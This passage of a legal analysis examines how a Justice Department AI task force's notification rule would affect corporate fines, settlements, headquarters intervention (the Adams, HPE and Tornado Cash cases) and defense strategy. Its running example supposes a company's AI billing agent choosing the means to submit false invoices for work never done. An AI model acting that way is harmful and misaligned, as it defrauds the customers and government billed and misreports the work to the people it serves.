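Prosecutors and companies use the Sentencing Guidelines as the starting point for a corporate fine. The calculation begins with a base fine, the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, a figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offense, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Multiplying the base fine by two numbers that depend on the company's culpability score gives the bottom and top of the fine range.

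Every company starts with a score of 5. It loses 2 points if it fully cooperates and accepts responsibility, or 5 if it also reported the offense promptly, before an investigation or an imminent threat of disclosure. The multipliers are 0.6 and 1.2 at a score of 3, and 0.05 and 0.2 at a score of 0 or below.

With a $10 million base fine, then:

- Cooperation and acceptance of responsibility alone: 5 − 2 = 3, for a range of $6 million to $12 million.
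- Self-reporting as well: 5 − 5 = 0, for a range of $0.5 million to $2 million.

So self-reporting reduces the bottom of the range by $5.5 million and the top by $10 million.

The $10 million base fine assumes that Calder did none of the work it billed for and so gained the full amount. The 2025 tables gave a smaller figure, $8.5 million, for a wire fraud of this size. If prosecutors proved that Calder intentionally used "sophisticated means", that figure would rise to $15 million and become the base fine. They would have trouble doing so because the agent chose the means and the clerk only approved the results. The Sentencing Commission sometimes revises the dollar amounts, so a lawyer should check the current tables, but the base fine can't be lower than the gain.

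The example also assumes that the clerk knew from the first week. If the clerk had noticed only halfway through, Calder could argue that the earlier $5 million wasn't a gain from a crime, which might halve the fine.

In this example, Calder has no criminal history and didn't obstruct the investigation, and the clerk had little authority. But if the finance chief had been willfully ignorant of the fraud, a company with 200 to 999 employees would get 3 extra points. Calder's range would then be $12 million to $24 million with cooperation alone, although a separate statute would generally limit the fine on a single count to twice the gain, or $20 million. If Calder had also self-reported, the range would be $6 million to $12 million, the same as for a company that hadn't self-reported but whose executives were innocent.

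The example gives Calder no credit for its compliance program. A program that meets the Guidelines' definition of "effective" lowers a company's score by 3 points, provided the company didn't unreasonably delay reporting the offense. If investigators had found the false invoices before Calder did, an effective program could still have lowered Calder's score from 3 to 0. The quality of Calder's AI controls would probably have its clearest effect on the fine through this credit.

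The enforcement policy then offers discounts from the bottom of the range. The Washington Times (2026) described it as a tiered system based on what companies do after they discover misconduct. The middle tier covers companies that cooperate and fix the problem but do not get a declination, either because they reported too late for it to count as voluntary or because of aggravating circumstances. They should normally get a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no outside monitor, and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the range. The Criminal Division's 2025 policy set the discount at 75 percent, so older summaries may be out of date.

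For all other companies, prosecutors can choose the form and length of the resolution, the compliance obligations and the penalty, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The discount for cooperation in this tier is at most 50 percent.

| What happened | Guidelines range | Likely result under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Calder reports first, and there are no aggravating circumstances | $0.5–2 million | Declination: no fine, but Calder repays $10 million |
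| Calder reports in good faith, but the department already knew | $6–12 million | Non-prosecution agreement and a fine of $1.5–3 million |
| Calder doesn't report, but cooperates and fixes the problem | $6–12 million | Prosecutors choose; a fine of at least $3 million |
| The same, and the finance chief was willfully ignorant | $12–24 million | Prosecutors choose; a fine of at least $6 million |

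A company that reports too late may therefore pay the same $3 million as one that never reported. The late reporter should still get a better form of agreement, but the case team decides where its fine falls between $1.5 million and $3 million. Two teams could reasonably set fines at opposite ends of that range for the same company.

### If the task force asks about the settlement

Suppose the department already knew about the invoices when Calder reported them. After a year of talks, the case team and Calder's lawyers agree in outline on a two-year non-prosecution agreement and a $2 million fine. The task force learned of Calder through the clerk's case and asked for notice, so the case team must notify it before signing.

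Calder might not know about the request, because the outline of the rule doesn't require prosecutors to tell the company. It also doesn't require them to let Calder's lawyers address the task force or to wait for a reply. The case team might send two paragraphs on a Monday and sign the settlement on Friday, or spend weeks answering questions about how the agent worked.

The task force has no veto, so the decision formally stays with the US attorney or the head of the Fraud Division, depending on who leads the case. But if the task force persuaded the deputy attorney general to order a higher fine or different terms, Calder would be negotiating with people who hadn't attended any of the meetings.

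### What a second reviewer would change

The most useful change would be more uniform terms, which the March policy has already partly achieved. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the policy replaced overlapping ones from the Criminal Division, the National Security Division and the US attorneys' offices, including recent guidance in Manhattan. The firm expected greater predictability but also questions about the transition. Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes the result as a single playbook for the department. Neither firm was writing about the task force, but if they're right, the task force has less inconsistency left to correct than it would have had a year earlier.

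The policy leaves open whether a $10 million loss is an aggravating circumstance, how large the discount should be, and what the company must do about its AI. The task force would matter most on these questions. Case teams have few AI settlements to copy, so one team might require Calder to stop using agents for billing, while another might accept a human check on every invoice above $10,000. A reviewer who had seen 20 such agreements could tell both teams which terms had worked.

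Those terms could also become standard. In the Department of Justice's announcement of its guidance, Weiss encouraged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". For companies in general, these are only suggestions. If the task force recommended them in every settlement, they would bind the companies that signed, and lawyers would advise other clients to adopt them too. The department could then create something close to an AI safety standard without a new law, despite its assurance that it won't be a general regulator. This is a prediction, and the department has not announced such a plan.

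The added delay is hard to measure, but it could be expensive. A federal agency can suspend a contractor from new work while an investigation continues. If Calder's lawyers cost $150,000 a month and the suspension costs it another $500,000 a month in lost profit, a two-month review would cost $1.3 million, almost two-thirds of the fine it is waiting to pay. A short deadline for the task force's comments would avoid most of this cost. Review delays foreign bribery settlements less because the headquarters lawyers who would review the terms usually negotiate them.

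A second reviewer could also make the case team's offer less certain. Prosecutors already tell companies that a proposed settlement needs their supervisors' approval, so another step wouldn't surprise Calder's lawyers. But the lawyers know the supervisors and can usually guess what they will accept, which they can't do with a new group that has published no criteria for settlements.

That uncertainty would affect the board's decision to report more than its decision to settle. By the time Calder is negotiating, it has handed over its evidence and can't take it back. But the next company with a misbehaving agent will look at what happened to Calder before deciding whether to report. If the task force persuaded prosecutors to replace an expected declination with a fine, fewer companies would come forward, and the department would lose cases it has no other way of finding.

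On the other hand, Calder would have less reason to fear a late objection from headquarters if the task force reviewed the broad terms of a deal before the case team offered it. The rule, as outlined, doesn't require that early review. The task force's agreement also wouldn't protect the company from more senior officials, including those who intervene for political reasons.

Civil claims could involve the most money, far more than the $2 million criminal fine. Under the False Claims Act, the government could sue Calder for three times its loss, or $30 million, plus a penalty for each false invoice. At 2025 rates, penalties on 400 invoices would add between about $5.7 million and $11.4 million. Even if Calder met the 30-day deadline and a court ordered only double damages, Calder would owe $20 million, including the $10 million it had to repay anyway.

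Calder could also owe that money without having committed a crime. Under the act, "knowingly" submitting a false claim includes doing so with reckless disregard for whether it is true. If Calder had given the agent access to the payment system, ignored obvious signs of trouble and never checked the agent's invoices, the government could argue that the company was reckless even if nobody knew about the false repairs.

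Dille reported that the task force coordinates both criminal and civil enforcement, so it would be well placed to arrange one settlement covering both. Calder could then pay once, count the repayment toward both cases, and avoid a lawsuit six months after the criminal investigation closed. The Justice Manual already encourages prosecutors and civil lawyers to coordinate penalties for the same conduct.

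The manual also warns prosecutors not to use the threat of criminal charges unfairly to extract civil payments. That limit is harder to respect when one group can comment on both the criminal and civil parts of a deal. If the task force asked the case team to delay the non-prosecution agreement until Calder had settled the civil claim, the department might call it coordination, but Calder's board would probably see it as pressure to accept the civil settlement amount.

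After a company signs a criminal resolution, the department's Corporate Enforcement Section will oversee its compliance, Appel reported. If Calder agreed to real-time monitoring of its billing agent, that section would have to decide whether the monitoring was good enough, and it might need technical help from the task force.

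## The Adams, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tornado Cash cases: when headquarters changes a case

Once headquarters knows about a case, it can do much more than comment on a settlement. In 2025 the Justice Department's leaders ordered prosecutors to drop corruption charges against New York mayor Eric Adams, took over the Hewlett Packard Enterprise merger settlement from their own antitrust officials, and issued a policy that led prosecutors to narrow the charges against a developer of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash.

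### Eric Adams: an order to drop the charges

In September 2024 a federal grand jury in Manhattan indicted Mayor Eric Adams on five counts, including bribery, wire fraud and soliciting campaign contributions from foreigners. Prosecutors alleged that he took travel benefits and illegal contributions from Turkish nationals.

Before indicting Adams, the Manhattan prosecutors told the department's leadership when they expected the indictment and consulted the Public Integrity Section, the corruption specialists at headquarters. The Justice Manual requires that consultation when charges could be seen as affecting an election. The AI rule requires less than that. But the leaders who had let the charges go ahead left with the Biden administration, and their successors didn't feel bound by the decision.

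On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, directed Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, to dismiss the case against Adams. Bove wanted prosecutors to be able to bring the charges again and said the office would review them after the November 2025 mayoral election. He hadn't assessed the strength of the evidence. His reasons were that the timing of the charges and later publicity by Damian Williams, the former US attorney, had made the case look political, and that the case was distracting Adams from dealing with illegal immigration and violent crime.

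Sassoon refused, and in the *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025) she told Attorney General Bondi that the department would be giving Adams leniency because he could use his position to help with the administration's policies, which other defendants couldn't do. She also argued that keeping the charges in reserve would amount to a threat if his help proved disappointing. Sassoon wrote that at a meeting on 31 January, Adams's lawyers had "repeatedly urged what amounted to a quid pro quo", and that Bove had ordered a prosecutor's notes to be collected afterward. Her office was ready to seek an additional obstruction charge, based on evidence that Adams had destroyed evidence and told others to do the same.

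Bove replied by letter the next day, accepting Sassoon's resignation and taking the case away from the Manhattan office (Department of Justice, 2025). He denied any quid pro quo and said he had objected to the note-taking during a conversation about leaks. He rejected the complaint that the process was superficial, because he had read the office's internal memos, met both sides and invited written arguments. He added that, because of the case, Adams had no security clearance and couldn't discuss urgent threats to the city with federal officials. Bove also called the legal theories behind the charges "extremely aggressive", although three days earlier he had left that question to Sassoon's office.

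Five lawyers who worked in or oversaw the Public Integrity Section resigned, as did Hagan Scotten, a member of the case team. According to news reports filed with the court, Bove gave the section's remaining prosecutors an hour to decide who would file the motion to dismiss. One of them agreed to do it.

Judge Dale Ho's *Opinion and Order* (2025) of 2 April rejected both of Bove's reasons. Ho found no evidence that the Manhattan prosecutors had acted improperly and considered that claim a pretext. The case also evidently wasn't stopping Adams from helping with immigration enforcement, since he had announced while still under indictment that he would let federal agents operate at the Rikers Island jail. Ho wrote, "Everything here smacks of a bargain," though Adams had sworn in court that nobody had promised him anything.

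Ho dismissed the charges anyway, because a court can't force the Justice Department to prosecute. If one prosecutor wants to drop a case for a bad reason, a judge can refuse and the department can assign somebody else, but that doesn't work when the department itself wants to drop the case. But Ho made the dismissal permanent, so the department couldn't use those charges as leverage over Adams. A department spokesman called the case "political weaponization and a waste of resources", The Seattle Medium reported.

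### Hewlett Packard Enterprise: a change of negotiators

The second dispute was over a civil lawsuit and involved one of the task force's current leaders. In January 2025 the department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for about $14 billion, saying the deal would harm competition in wireless equipment for large companies, universities and hospitals, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ ‘Perverted Justice’ in HPE Deal, Dismissed Official Says* (2025).

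HPE offered to sell a networking business called Instant On, but the government told the company the offer was "inadequate". On 25 June Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff, told HPE that Stanley Woodward, then the acting associate attorney general, would take over the negotiations. The department filed a settlement two days later. This chronology comes from the judge in the case, as reported by the Daily Journal, not from Woodward's critics.

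Under the settlement, HPE would sell Instant On and license the source code of AI software that helps run Juniper's wireless networks. In July the department fired two senior antitrust officials, Roger Alford and William Rinner. Alford said in a speech the following month that Mizelle and Woodward had "perverted justice", but that he was limited in what he could reveal. MLex (2025) reported that the department dismissed him as "the James Comey of antitrust", driven by ego and self-promotion. Officials told Axios in July 2025 that the settlement served national security because a stronger HPE could compete with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker.

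The Tunney Act, a 1974 law, requires a judge to decide whether such a settlement is in the public interest. The *Comments of Former Professional Employees of the Antitrust Division* cited Alford's request that the court find out how the department had reached this one. A dozen states, led by Colorado, also wanted to investigate, and Judge Casey Pitts allowed them to seek evidence, according to The Star's *HPE-Juniper deal still under fire after DoJ approval* (2026). They got nearly three months of document requests and depositions, according to HPE's law firm, Gibson Dunn. Law360 reported that the department opposed live testimony, arguing that Pitts already had enough information.

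Pitts approved the settlement on 12 August 2026, finding it in the public interest. But he also found that HPE had violated the Tunney Act's disclosure requirement by not reporting that one of its lobbyists had spoken with Woodward and Mizelle. Legal experts questioned whether the act can still restrain the department, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026).

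The California Attorney General's Office, which had opposed the settlement, said Pitts approved it under duress because the department had threatened to drop the lawsuit. That is a losing party's account of the ruling, but Pitts did face much the same problem as Ho. He could reject the agreement but couldn't make the department keep fighting the merger.

His approval rebuts the claim that the deal was unlawful, but it doesn't show whether the Antitrust Division would have won more if Woodward had left it in charge.

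### Tornado Cash: a policy that narrowed the charges

Tornado Cash is software that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It pools deposits from many users, who can later withdraw the same amount to a new account that is hard to link to the old one. Some people use it for privacy, but North Korean hackers have used it to launder stolen money. In August 2023 prosecutors in Manhattan charged Roman Storm, one of its developers, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions, and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

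On 7 April 2025 Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, issued a memo titled *Ending Regulation by Prosecution*. He wrote that the department was not a regulator of digital assets. It would stop pursuing exchanges, wallets and "mixers" such as Tornado Cash for what their users did, and concentrate on people who defrauded investors or used cryptocurrency for crimes such as terrorism and drug trafficking. He told prosecutors not to charge anyone with failing to register or get a license unless the person knew of the requirement and willfully ignored it, and to close investigations that didn't fit the policy. He also disbanded the department's cryptocurrency enforcement team.

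In May the Manhattan office told the judge that it and the deputy attorney general's office had reviewed Storm's case, which had looked like an obvious candidate for dismissal, and found it consistent with the memo. Jay Clayton, now of the Super Intelligence Force, led the office by then. Prosecutors dropped the allegation that Storm had conspired to run a business without registering it. They kept the rest of that count, which accused him of conspiring to transmit money he knew came from crime, and both other counts.

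On 6 August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the narrowed count, which carries up to five years in prison, and couldn't agree on the others. Two weeks later Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Criminal Division, said in a speech that the department wouldn't approve new charges of this kind when the software was truly decentralized and the defendant had no control of users' money. Storm had argued that Tornado Cash met this description, so a developer who did the same thing today might never face the charge on which Storm was convicted.

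Storm asked the judge to acquit him. In March 2026, prosecutors reportedly sought a retrial on the two undecided counts. The docket may show later rulings.

The developers of another mixer, Samourai Wallet, also cited Blanche's memo when they asked prosecutors to drop their case. The Manhattan office went ahead, and the two men pleaded guilty to a similar conspiracy in July 2025. A judge sentenced one to five years in prison and the other to four.

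### A policy for everyone or an order in one case

Blanche's memo had some advantages over Bove's order. It covered anyone who ran a mixer, an exchange or a wallet, regardless of what that person could offer the administration. Lawyers for Storm and the Samourai developers could quote it, and prosecutors elsewhere could read it before working another year on a doubtful case. Few other defendants could ask for what Adams got, because he was mayor of a city whose jail federal immigration agents wanted to enter.

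A published policy can still be unfair. It can favor a whole industry as easily as an order can favor one person, and it affects many more cases. Prosecutors may also apply it in ways its readers don't expect. A developer who read in the memo that the department would stop pursuing mixers for their users' crimes might not have expected Storm's trial three months later. Prosecutors could reply that the charges were based on what Storm himself knew and did, but he could hardly have been sure from the memo that they would make that distinction.

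Headquarters also sometimes has good reason to intervene in a single case. If an indictment would expose an informant in another investigation, the deputy attorney general needs to stop it that week, without waiting to write a general policy. One way to judge such an order is to ask whether the department would be willing to apply the same reason to everybody. It could easily tell prosecutors to delay any charges that would endanger an informant, but it would have more trouble announcing that officials who help with the president's policies can have their indictments dismissed, which is the implication Ho found "disturbing".

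The public learned so much about the Adams and HPE disputes largely because the law required a judge to review each outcome. Prosecutors need a court's permission to dismiss an indictment, and the Tunney Act required Pitts to examine the merger settlement. Under the AI rule, however, prosecutors notify headquarters before they file charges. If officials stopped a case then, nobody would have to file a motion or explain the decision to a judge. Prosecutors on the case could resign in protest, as Sassoon did, but grand jury secrecy would restrict what they could say about the evidence.

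I think the most important difference between the Adams case and a future AI case is that, with early enough notice, an official who wanted to protect a suspect could avoid the kind of hearing that embarrassed the department in 2025.

### Promoting AI while prosecuting its misuse

These three disputes show what headquarters can do, but not how the task force will act. The task force didn't exist at the time, none of the three was a prosecution for AI crime, and Woodward's conduct in one merger settlement is weak evidence of how he would handle an indictment.

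The task force has to help American AI grow as well as prosecute its misuse, which gives people a reason to ask about political influence. In the Department of Justice's December announcement, Weiss cited a "commitment to balance innovation and sound governance". A month earlier he had said the department would protect "all Americans and our business interests", according to J News Network. Bondi's memo for the AI Litigation Task Force, now part of the new group, was more one-sided. She wanted its lawsuits to let AI companies "be free to innovate", as quoted in JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*.

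These goals are usually compatible. Convicting someone who stole a model helps the company that built it, and convicting a founder who faked a product makes it easier for honest startups to raise money.

They conflict when the suspect is a leading AI company. An indictment could scare off its customers and delay products that the administration wants Americans to build before China does. Prosecutors may properly consider some of this, since under the Justice Manual they have long had to weigh the harm to innocent employees and shareholders when deciding whether to charge a company. But a small company that committed the same fraud couldn't argue that the country needs it to win a technological race.

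In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics persuaded Congress that it was putting promotion first, and Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The comparison isn't exact, because the task force doesn't license anything and every prosecutor has to weigh competing public interests. Still, Woodward and Weiss are each responsible for both of the task force's goals.

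The task force is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, whose members want AI companies to report incidents to them. So a chatbot maker could be negotiating with White House officials over incident reports while under investigation for inventing its revenue. Its lawyers could hint at a trade by saying that the investigation was making it hard for the company to cooperate fully with the government, which is close to what Adams's lawyers wrote to Bove about immigration.

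Political pressure could also make prosecutors more aggressive. Smalley reported that the administration faces a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers over its hands-off approach to AI regulation. After a serious AI accident, officials might want to charge somebody quickly, and they would know from the notices which cases were nearly ready.

### Who should have the last word

Bove's letter to Sassoon contains a serious argument for central control, even if one objects to how he used it. Voters elect the president, and the Senate confirms the attorney general. A US attorney who ignores their policies substitutes a personal view for one that voters can reject at the next election. Bove quoted Robert Jackson, who said as attorney general in 1940 that "some measure of centralized control" over federal prosecutors was necessary. Sassoon had used the same speech against him, quoting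 its warning about prosecutors who act from bad motives.

Jackson also worried about prosecutors who choose a person first and then look for a crime. Headquarters can protect people from that. If a US attorney planning to run for governor were tempted to indict a famous AI founder on a weak theory, a skeptical official in Washington could prevent years of damage. Bove accused Williams of this sort of ambition. Ho found no support for the claim that it had tainted the Adams case, but the risk exists in any office that brings prominent cases.

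Expertise is another reason. Prosecutors in an office that handles one theft of an AI model in five years may not know what the stolen files are worth or how a rival could use them. The task force's staff should eventually know more, if it hires the right people.

National security may be the strongest argument for headquarters involvement in AI cases. Intelligence agencies might be watching a suspected chip smuggler to find the buyer, or the military might depend on a company that prosecutors are about to charge. The government can't share every such secret with 94 US attorneys' offices. Bove made a version of this point when he told Sassoon that local officials "lack access to all relevant information".

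But people outside headquarters can't check such a claim when the information is secret. In the Adams case, Ho could compare the department's immigration argument with a public record, and he found the argument unsubstantiated.

The argument from elections has a similar weakness, because voters can hold a president responsible only for decisions they know about. Ho described part of his role as exposing the department's reasons so that the public could judge them. The outline of the AI rule gives nobody that role before charges are filed. In August 2026, Blanche said that he would "of course" consider Trump's opinion on reviving prosecutions, but that the president didn't expect him simply to say yes (Zimmermann, 2026, *Blanche says 'of course' he'll consider Trump's opinion on reviving prosecutions*).

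The main worry is that officials will use early notice of cases to reward friends or punish critics. People have already accused the department of both in foreign bribery cases, saying that Gautam Adani's planned American investment helped him and that the department indicted Smartmatic's parent for political reasons. The department denies both accusations.

The notification rule would make it easier for officials to do favors for AI companies than to retaliate against them. An official who wants to protect a company only has to learn of the case in time and persuade the deputy attorney general to stop it. Punishing a company requires agents, evidence and a grand jury willing to indict, none of which a notice supplies. Retaliation is easier once prosecutors have a real case. Headquarters could then insist on a guilty plea from a company that had criticized the administration, even if a friendlier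 company would have received a non-prosecution agreement for the same conduct, and the company might never learn that anyone had intervened.

A written record would make both abuses riskier, but the outline of the AI rule doesn't mention one. The department could require task force officials to put any objection to a case in writing, with their reasons, and to list everyone outside the department who had contacted them about the company. Congress or the department's inspector general could later compare how different companies were treated. People sometimes ignore disclosure duties, as HPE did when it failed to report its lobbyist's calls, though the states' challenge brought those calls to light.

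## What the rule changes for defense counsel

A defendant almost certainly can't get an indictment thrown out just because prosecutors failed to notify the task force. The rule is an instruction from the attorney general to the department's lawyers, and courts don't usually let defendants enforce such instructions. In practice, the rule gives defense lawyers another office in Washington they can try to persuade, though doing so isn't always wise.

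### Why a missed notice won't defeat a charge

The Justice Manual "may not be relied upon to create any rights" enforceable in a civil or criminal case, according to the current wording quoted by Vaquill, a legal-technology company. The Department of Justice used the same disclaimer in 2009, when the manual was called the United States Attorneys' Manual. Blanche's memo probably has its own disclaimer, as Bondi's charging memo does.

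Courts reached much the same position without relying on disclaimers. In *Sullivan v. United States* (1954), a US attorney took a tax case to a grand jury without the permission from Washington that a department circular required. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand and treated the circular as an internal housekeeping rule. The task force rule requires only notice, not approval, so a judge is even less likely to act when a prosecutor violates it.

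The leading case is *United States v. Caceres* (1979). Tax agents had secretly recorded Alfredo Caceres, whom they suspected of bribing an auditor. The Internal Revenue Service's manual required the Justice Department's approval for such recordings, and the agents hadn't properly obtained it for two of the three meetings. The Court allowed the recordings as evidence anyway, because neither the Constitution nor a statute required the approval and Caceres hadn't relied on the rule. The majority also worried that agencies would write fewer rules for themselves if breaking one could lose them a case. The same argument would apply to the task force, because Blanche would have good reason to withdraw the notice rule if a missed notice could void an indictment.

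A defendant might have a remedy for a violation if Congress put the rule into a statute. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court suppressed wiretap evidence because the wiretap law specified who had to approve applications and a different official had approved this one. Courts also sometimes hold agencies to published regulations that protect individuals, but they probably wouldn't enforce an internal memo about which officials to notify.

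A missed notice could still matter to the department itself. In *Rinaldi v. United States* (1977), the government asked to give up a conviction because prosecutors had broken a department policy against retrying people for conduct a state had already prosecuted. The Supreme Court said the trial judge should have agreed. A lawyer who learns that a case team skipped the notice should therefore complain to the department, not the judge, though the most likely remedy is a late notice.

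### Selective prosecution and internal records

Some defendants will have a more serious complaint, that prosecutors charged them and let someone else off for the same conduct. *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) makes this complaint very hard to use in court. Christopher Armstrong and other Black defendants, charged with dealing crack cocaine in Los Angeles, said prosecutors had singled them out by race. Their evidence was that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases the local federal defender's office closed in 1991. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough even to get the government's records, because it didn't identify anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't.

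To win a selective prosecution claim, a defendant must show both that similar people weren't prosecuted and that prosecutors chose the defendant for a forbidden reason, such as race, religion or political speech. If a founder in Ohio faces prison for faking an AI product and a founder in Texas got a non-prosecution agreement for the same lie, the treatment is inconsistent, but it is unconstitutional only if prosecutors chose the Ohio founder for a forbidden reason.

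The task force's notices might contain the comparisons a defendant needs to show unequal treatment. But under *Armstrong*, the defendant must already have some evidence of it before a judge will order the government to hand over such records. Rule 16, the federal criminal discovery rule, also generally exempts internal documents that prosecutors write while working on a case. Prosecutors must still disclose important evidence that favors the defense under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). If a notice mentions that a key witness changed his story, the defense is entitled to that fact, but usually not to the notice itself.

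Public records requests are slow and have exemptions for the same kinds of documents. In 2016 a federal appeals court largely upheld the department's refusal to release its own guide to prosecutors' disclosure duties. Blanche's 13 October memo is a better target for a request than the notices because it isn't about any one defendant. Holder's computer-crime memo became public through a lawsuit, after two years.

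### What counsel can do before charges

Many defendants won't have a lawyer until after they are arrested, so the options below mostly help companies and people who have received a subpoena or a letter warning that they are under investigation. These options also favor clients who can pay. A public defender with a client accused of sending AI-written scam emails is unlikely to spend a week preparing a presentation for officials in Washington.

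The easiest step for defense counsel is to ask the prosecutors whether they have notified the task force. If they have, charges may be close, and someone at headquarters may be reading about the client. Prosecutors don't have to answer. The question can also backfire, because prosecutors who considered the AI incidental might decide to send a notice after all, which would draw unwanted attention to the client.

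A lawyer can also ask to meet the task force, most obviously its leaders, Woodward and Weiss. The outline of the rule doesn't entitle the defense to a meeting, but Blanche has encouraged something similar before. *DOJ's Blanche Says Scrutiny Is On Crypto Crimes, Not Coders* (Keely, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he said lawyers for cryptocurrency developers "should feel very comfortable communicating" with his office to make sure prosecutors followed his 2025 memo. Those lawyers had a published policy to cite, but there is no published charging policy for individuals in AI cases, so defense lawyers would have less to hold the task force to.

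A meeting is most useful when the objection applies beyond one case, such as an objection to holding a developer responsible for what strangers did with its model. An official who has to consider future prosecutions may take that objection more seriously than a prosecutor who has spent years on this one.

The main risk of asking the task force to intervene is that the case team will resent it. If the task force declines, the same prosecutors will decide what plea to offer and whether to recommend a shorter sentence in return for cooperation. They will also have heard the defense's best arguments before trial. Defense lawyers usually limit the damage by going first to the team's supervisor and then to the US attorney, and by telling the team before they contact Washington. They should also get a written agreement on how the government may use what they say, since courts have sometimes admitted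 a lawyer's statements against the client.

Counsel's relationships with officials at headquarters may not last long either. A top legal adviser to Blanche announced his departure on the Friday after the November midterms, one of several senior resignations that week, according to Law360's *Top Blanche Adviser Among Latest To Exit DOJ*. An assurance that only one official remembers is of little use if that official leaves.

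### Arguing that a case is or isn't about AI

Lawyers can often argue either side of whether a case counts as AI-related. A developer of AI models might want the task force involved, because the task force also has to promote American AI. Its lawyers could cite the department's December guidance, which uses the broad statutory definition of AI (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*).

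An individual accused of an ordinary scam would usually prefer the opposite, because being one of the first "AI criminals" is a bad position to negotiate from. The defendant's lawyer can quote another line from the guidance, "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense," and argue that a false invoice is the same offense whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Either argument can backfire. A company that calls its case routine billing fraud will find it awkward to argue a month later that nobody could have foreseen what its AI agent did. A company that insists the case is about AI invites questions about its AI controls, which may be poor.

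Those questions will partly be about records. The guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI did. It specifically mentions zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider of an AI model doesn't keep the prompts and answers. Prosecutors are supposed to ask whether choosing that arrangement was reasonable given the risks. A company might have chosen it for good privacy reasons, but counsel who wants to argue that the software acted unexpectedly still has to prove that it did. Counsel's first job after a subpoena arrives is therefore to stop any automatic deletion, including at outside vendors, before deciding whether to call the case AI-related.

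The guidance also helps counsel answer the common argument that a company's deficient controls prove a culpable state of mind. Under the guidance, prosecutors may judge controls deficient without that judgment "necessarily establishing mental state," although Robinson notes exceptions for laws such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which punishes some control failures directly. Blanche sent the guidance to every US attorney, so counsel can raise this point with the case team's supervisors even though no court would enforce it.

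### Comparable cases and unfinished deals

Comparisons with other cases that would fail in court under *Armstrong* can still persuade prosecutors in a meeting. If the department gave a non-prosecution agreement to one company that exaggerated its AI, the next company's lawyers can ask what makes their client's conduct worse. The argument is strongest when the facts of the earlier case are public and the client responded better than the earlier company did after discovering the problem. Picking one lenient outcome from many makes the argument weakest, because prosecutors can find the harsh ones. They may also know of declinations or aggravating facts that never became public.

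Large firms have an advantage in judging prosecutors' offers because their lawyers remember unpublished outcomes from other clients' cases. They generally can't cite those cases without those clients' permission, but they can tell the current client whether an offer is unusually harsh.

Counsel should also check any comparison with past cases against the department's current priorities. In its fall memo on corporate fraud, the department told prosecutors to give great weight to immigration offenses, threats to national security, and harm to government programs, Law360 reported. A startup that deceived only private investors can point out that none of these applies. A lenient outcome from 2024 may do little to help a startup that sent restricted chips abroad.

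The rule doesn't require the task force to clear a resolution. If prosecutors offer one, asking about clearance would tell counsel less than asking whether the task force has requested notice, whether prosecutors have given it, and who else must sign off.

Asking prosecutors early which approvals a deal needs can prevent a late surprise. In *Mabry v. Johnson* (1984), a prosecutor withdrew a plea offer after the defendant had accepted it, and the Supreme Court held that the defendant had no constitutional right to the original deal because he hadn't yet pleaded guilty. Prosecutors could therefore withdraw an accepted deal if the task force objects before the client pleads guilty. But asking may lead a cautious case team to send the task force a deal it hadn't asked to see. When a client has unusually good terms, I think it's often better to ask only about the approvals the team already expects,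 and to sign quickly.

The task force could be more useful for finding out which other offices are interested in a case. A plea agreement with one US attorney's office often binds only that office. A company should want every interested office to sign the agreement or confirm that it doesn't plan its own case, given the risk of parallel investigations that Day and colleagues described. The task force might be able to identify those offices because it receives notices from across the country, but the outline of the rule doesn't require it to tell the defense.

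### The deadlines in one case

All of these conversations take time, and a defendant can't always control how much time is available. Suppose the founder of an AI startup emailed a customer on 15 January 2022, falsely claiming that software did work her employees were doing by hand, and prosecutors are considering a wire fraud charge. The usual limitation period is five years, so a grand jury has until 15 January 2027 to indict her for that email.

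In early December 2026, agents learn that she has bought a one-way ticket abroad. They arrest her on a complaint on Monday, 14 December. Under the Speedy Trial Act, prosecutors then have 30 days, until 13 January, to file an indictment. The complaint doesn't stop the five-year limit from running, so that limit expires the same week.

If a complaint counts as a charge under the notification rule, the task force should have heard about the case before the arrest. If only an indictment counts, the case team could wait until 12 January to notify it. The founder's lawyer can't know which reading applies and has a month, including Christmas, so a lawyer who wants a meeting should probably ask for it in the first week.

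The two sides can also agree to more time. On 21 December the founder's lawyer signs a tolling agreement, a contract that suspends the limitation period, for 90 days, which moves the five-year deadline to 15 April. The agreement doesn't extend the Speedy Trial Act's deadline. The Supreme Court held in *Zedner v. United States* (2006) that a defendant can't waive the Act's protections in advance, so a judge has to find that a delay serves the ends of justice. If the judge excludes four weeks for plea talks, prosecutors have until 10 February.

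| Deadline for an indictment | Original date | After the extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after arrest | 13 January 2027 | 10 February 2027 |
| Five years after the email | 15 January 2027 | 15 April 2027 |

Only the earlier date matters for the talks, so the founder has gained four weeks rather than 90 days. The tolling agreement also creates a risk for her, because prosecutors could miss the February deadline and still have about two months to indict her. Without the agreement, if they had missed the 13 January deadline, the judge would have had to dismiss the complaint. Even if the judge let them try again, they would have had only two days left on the limitation period.

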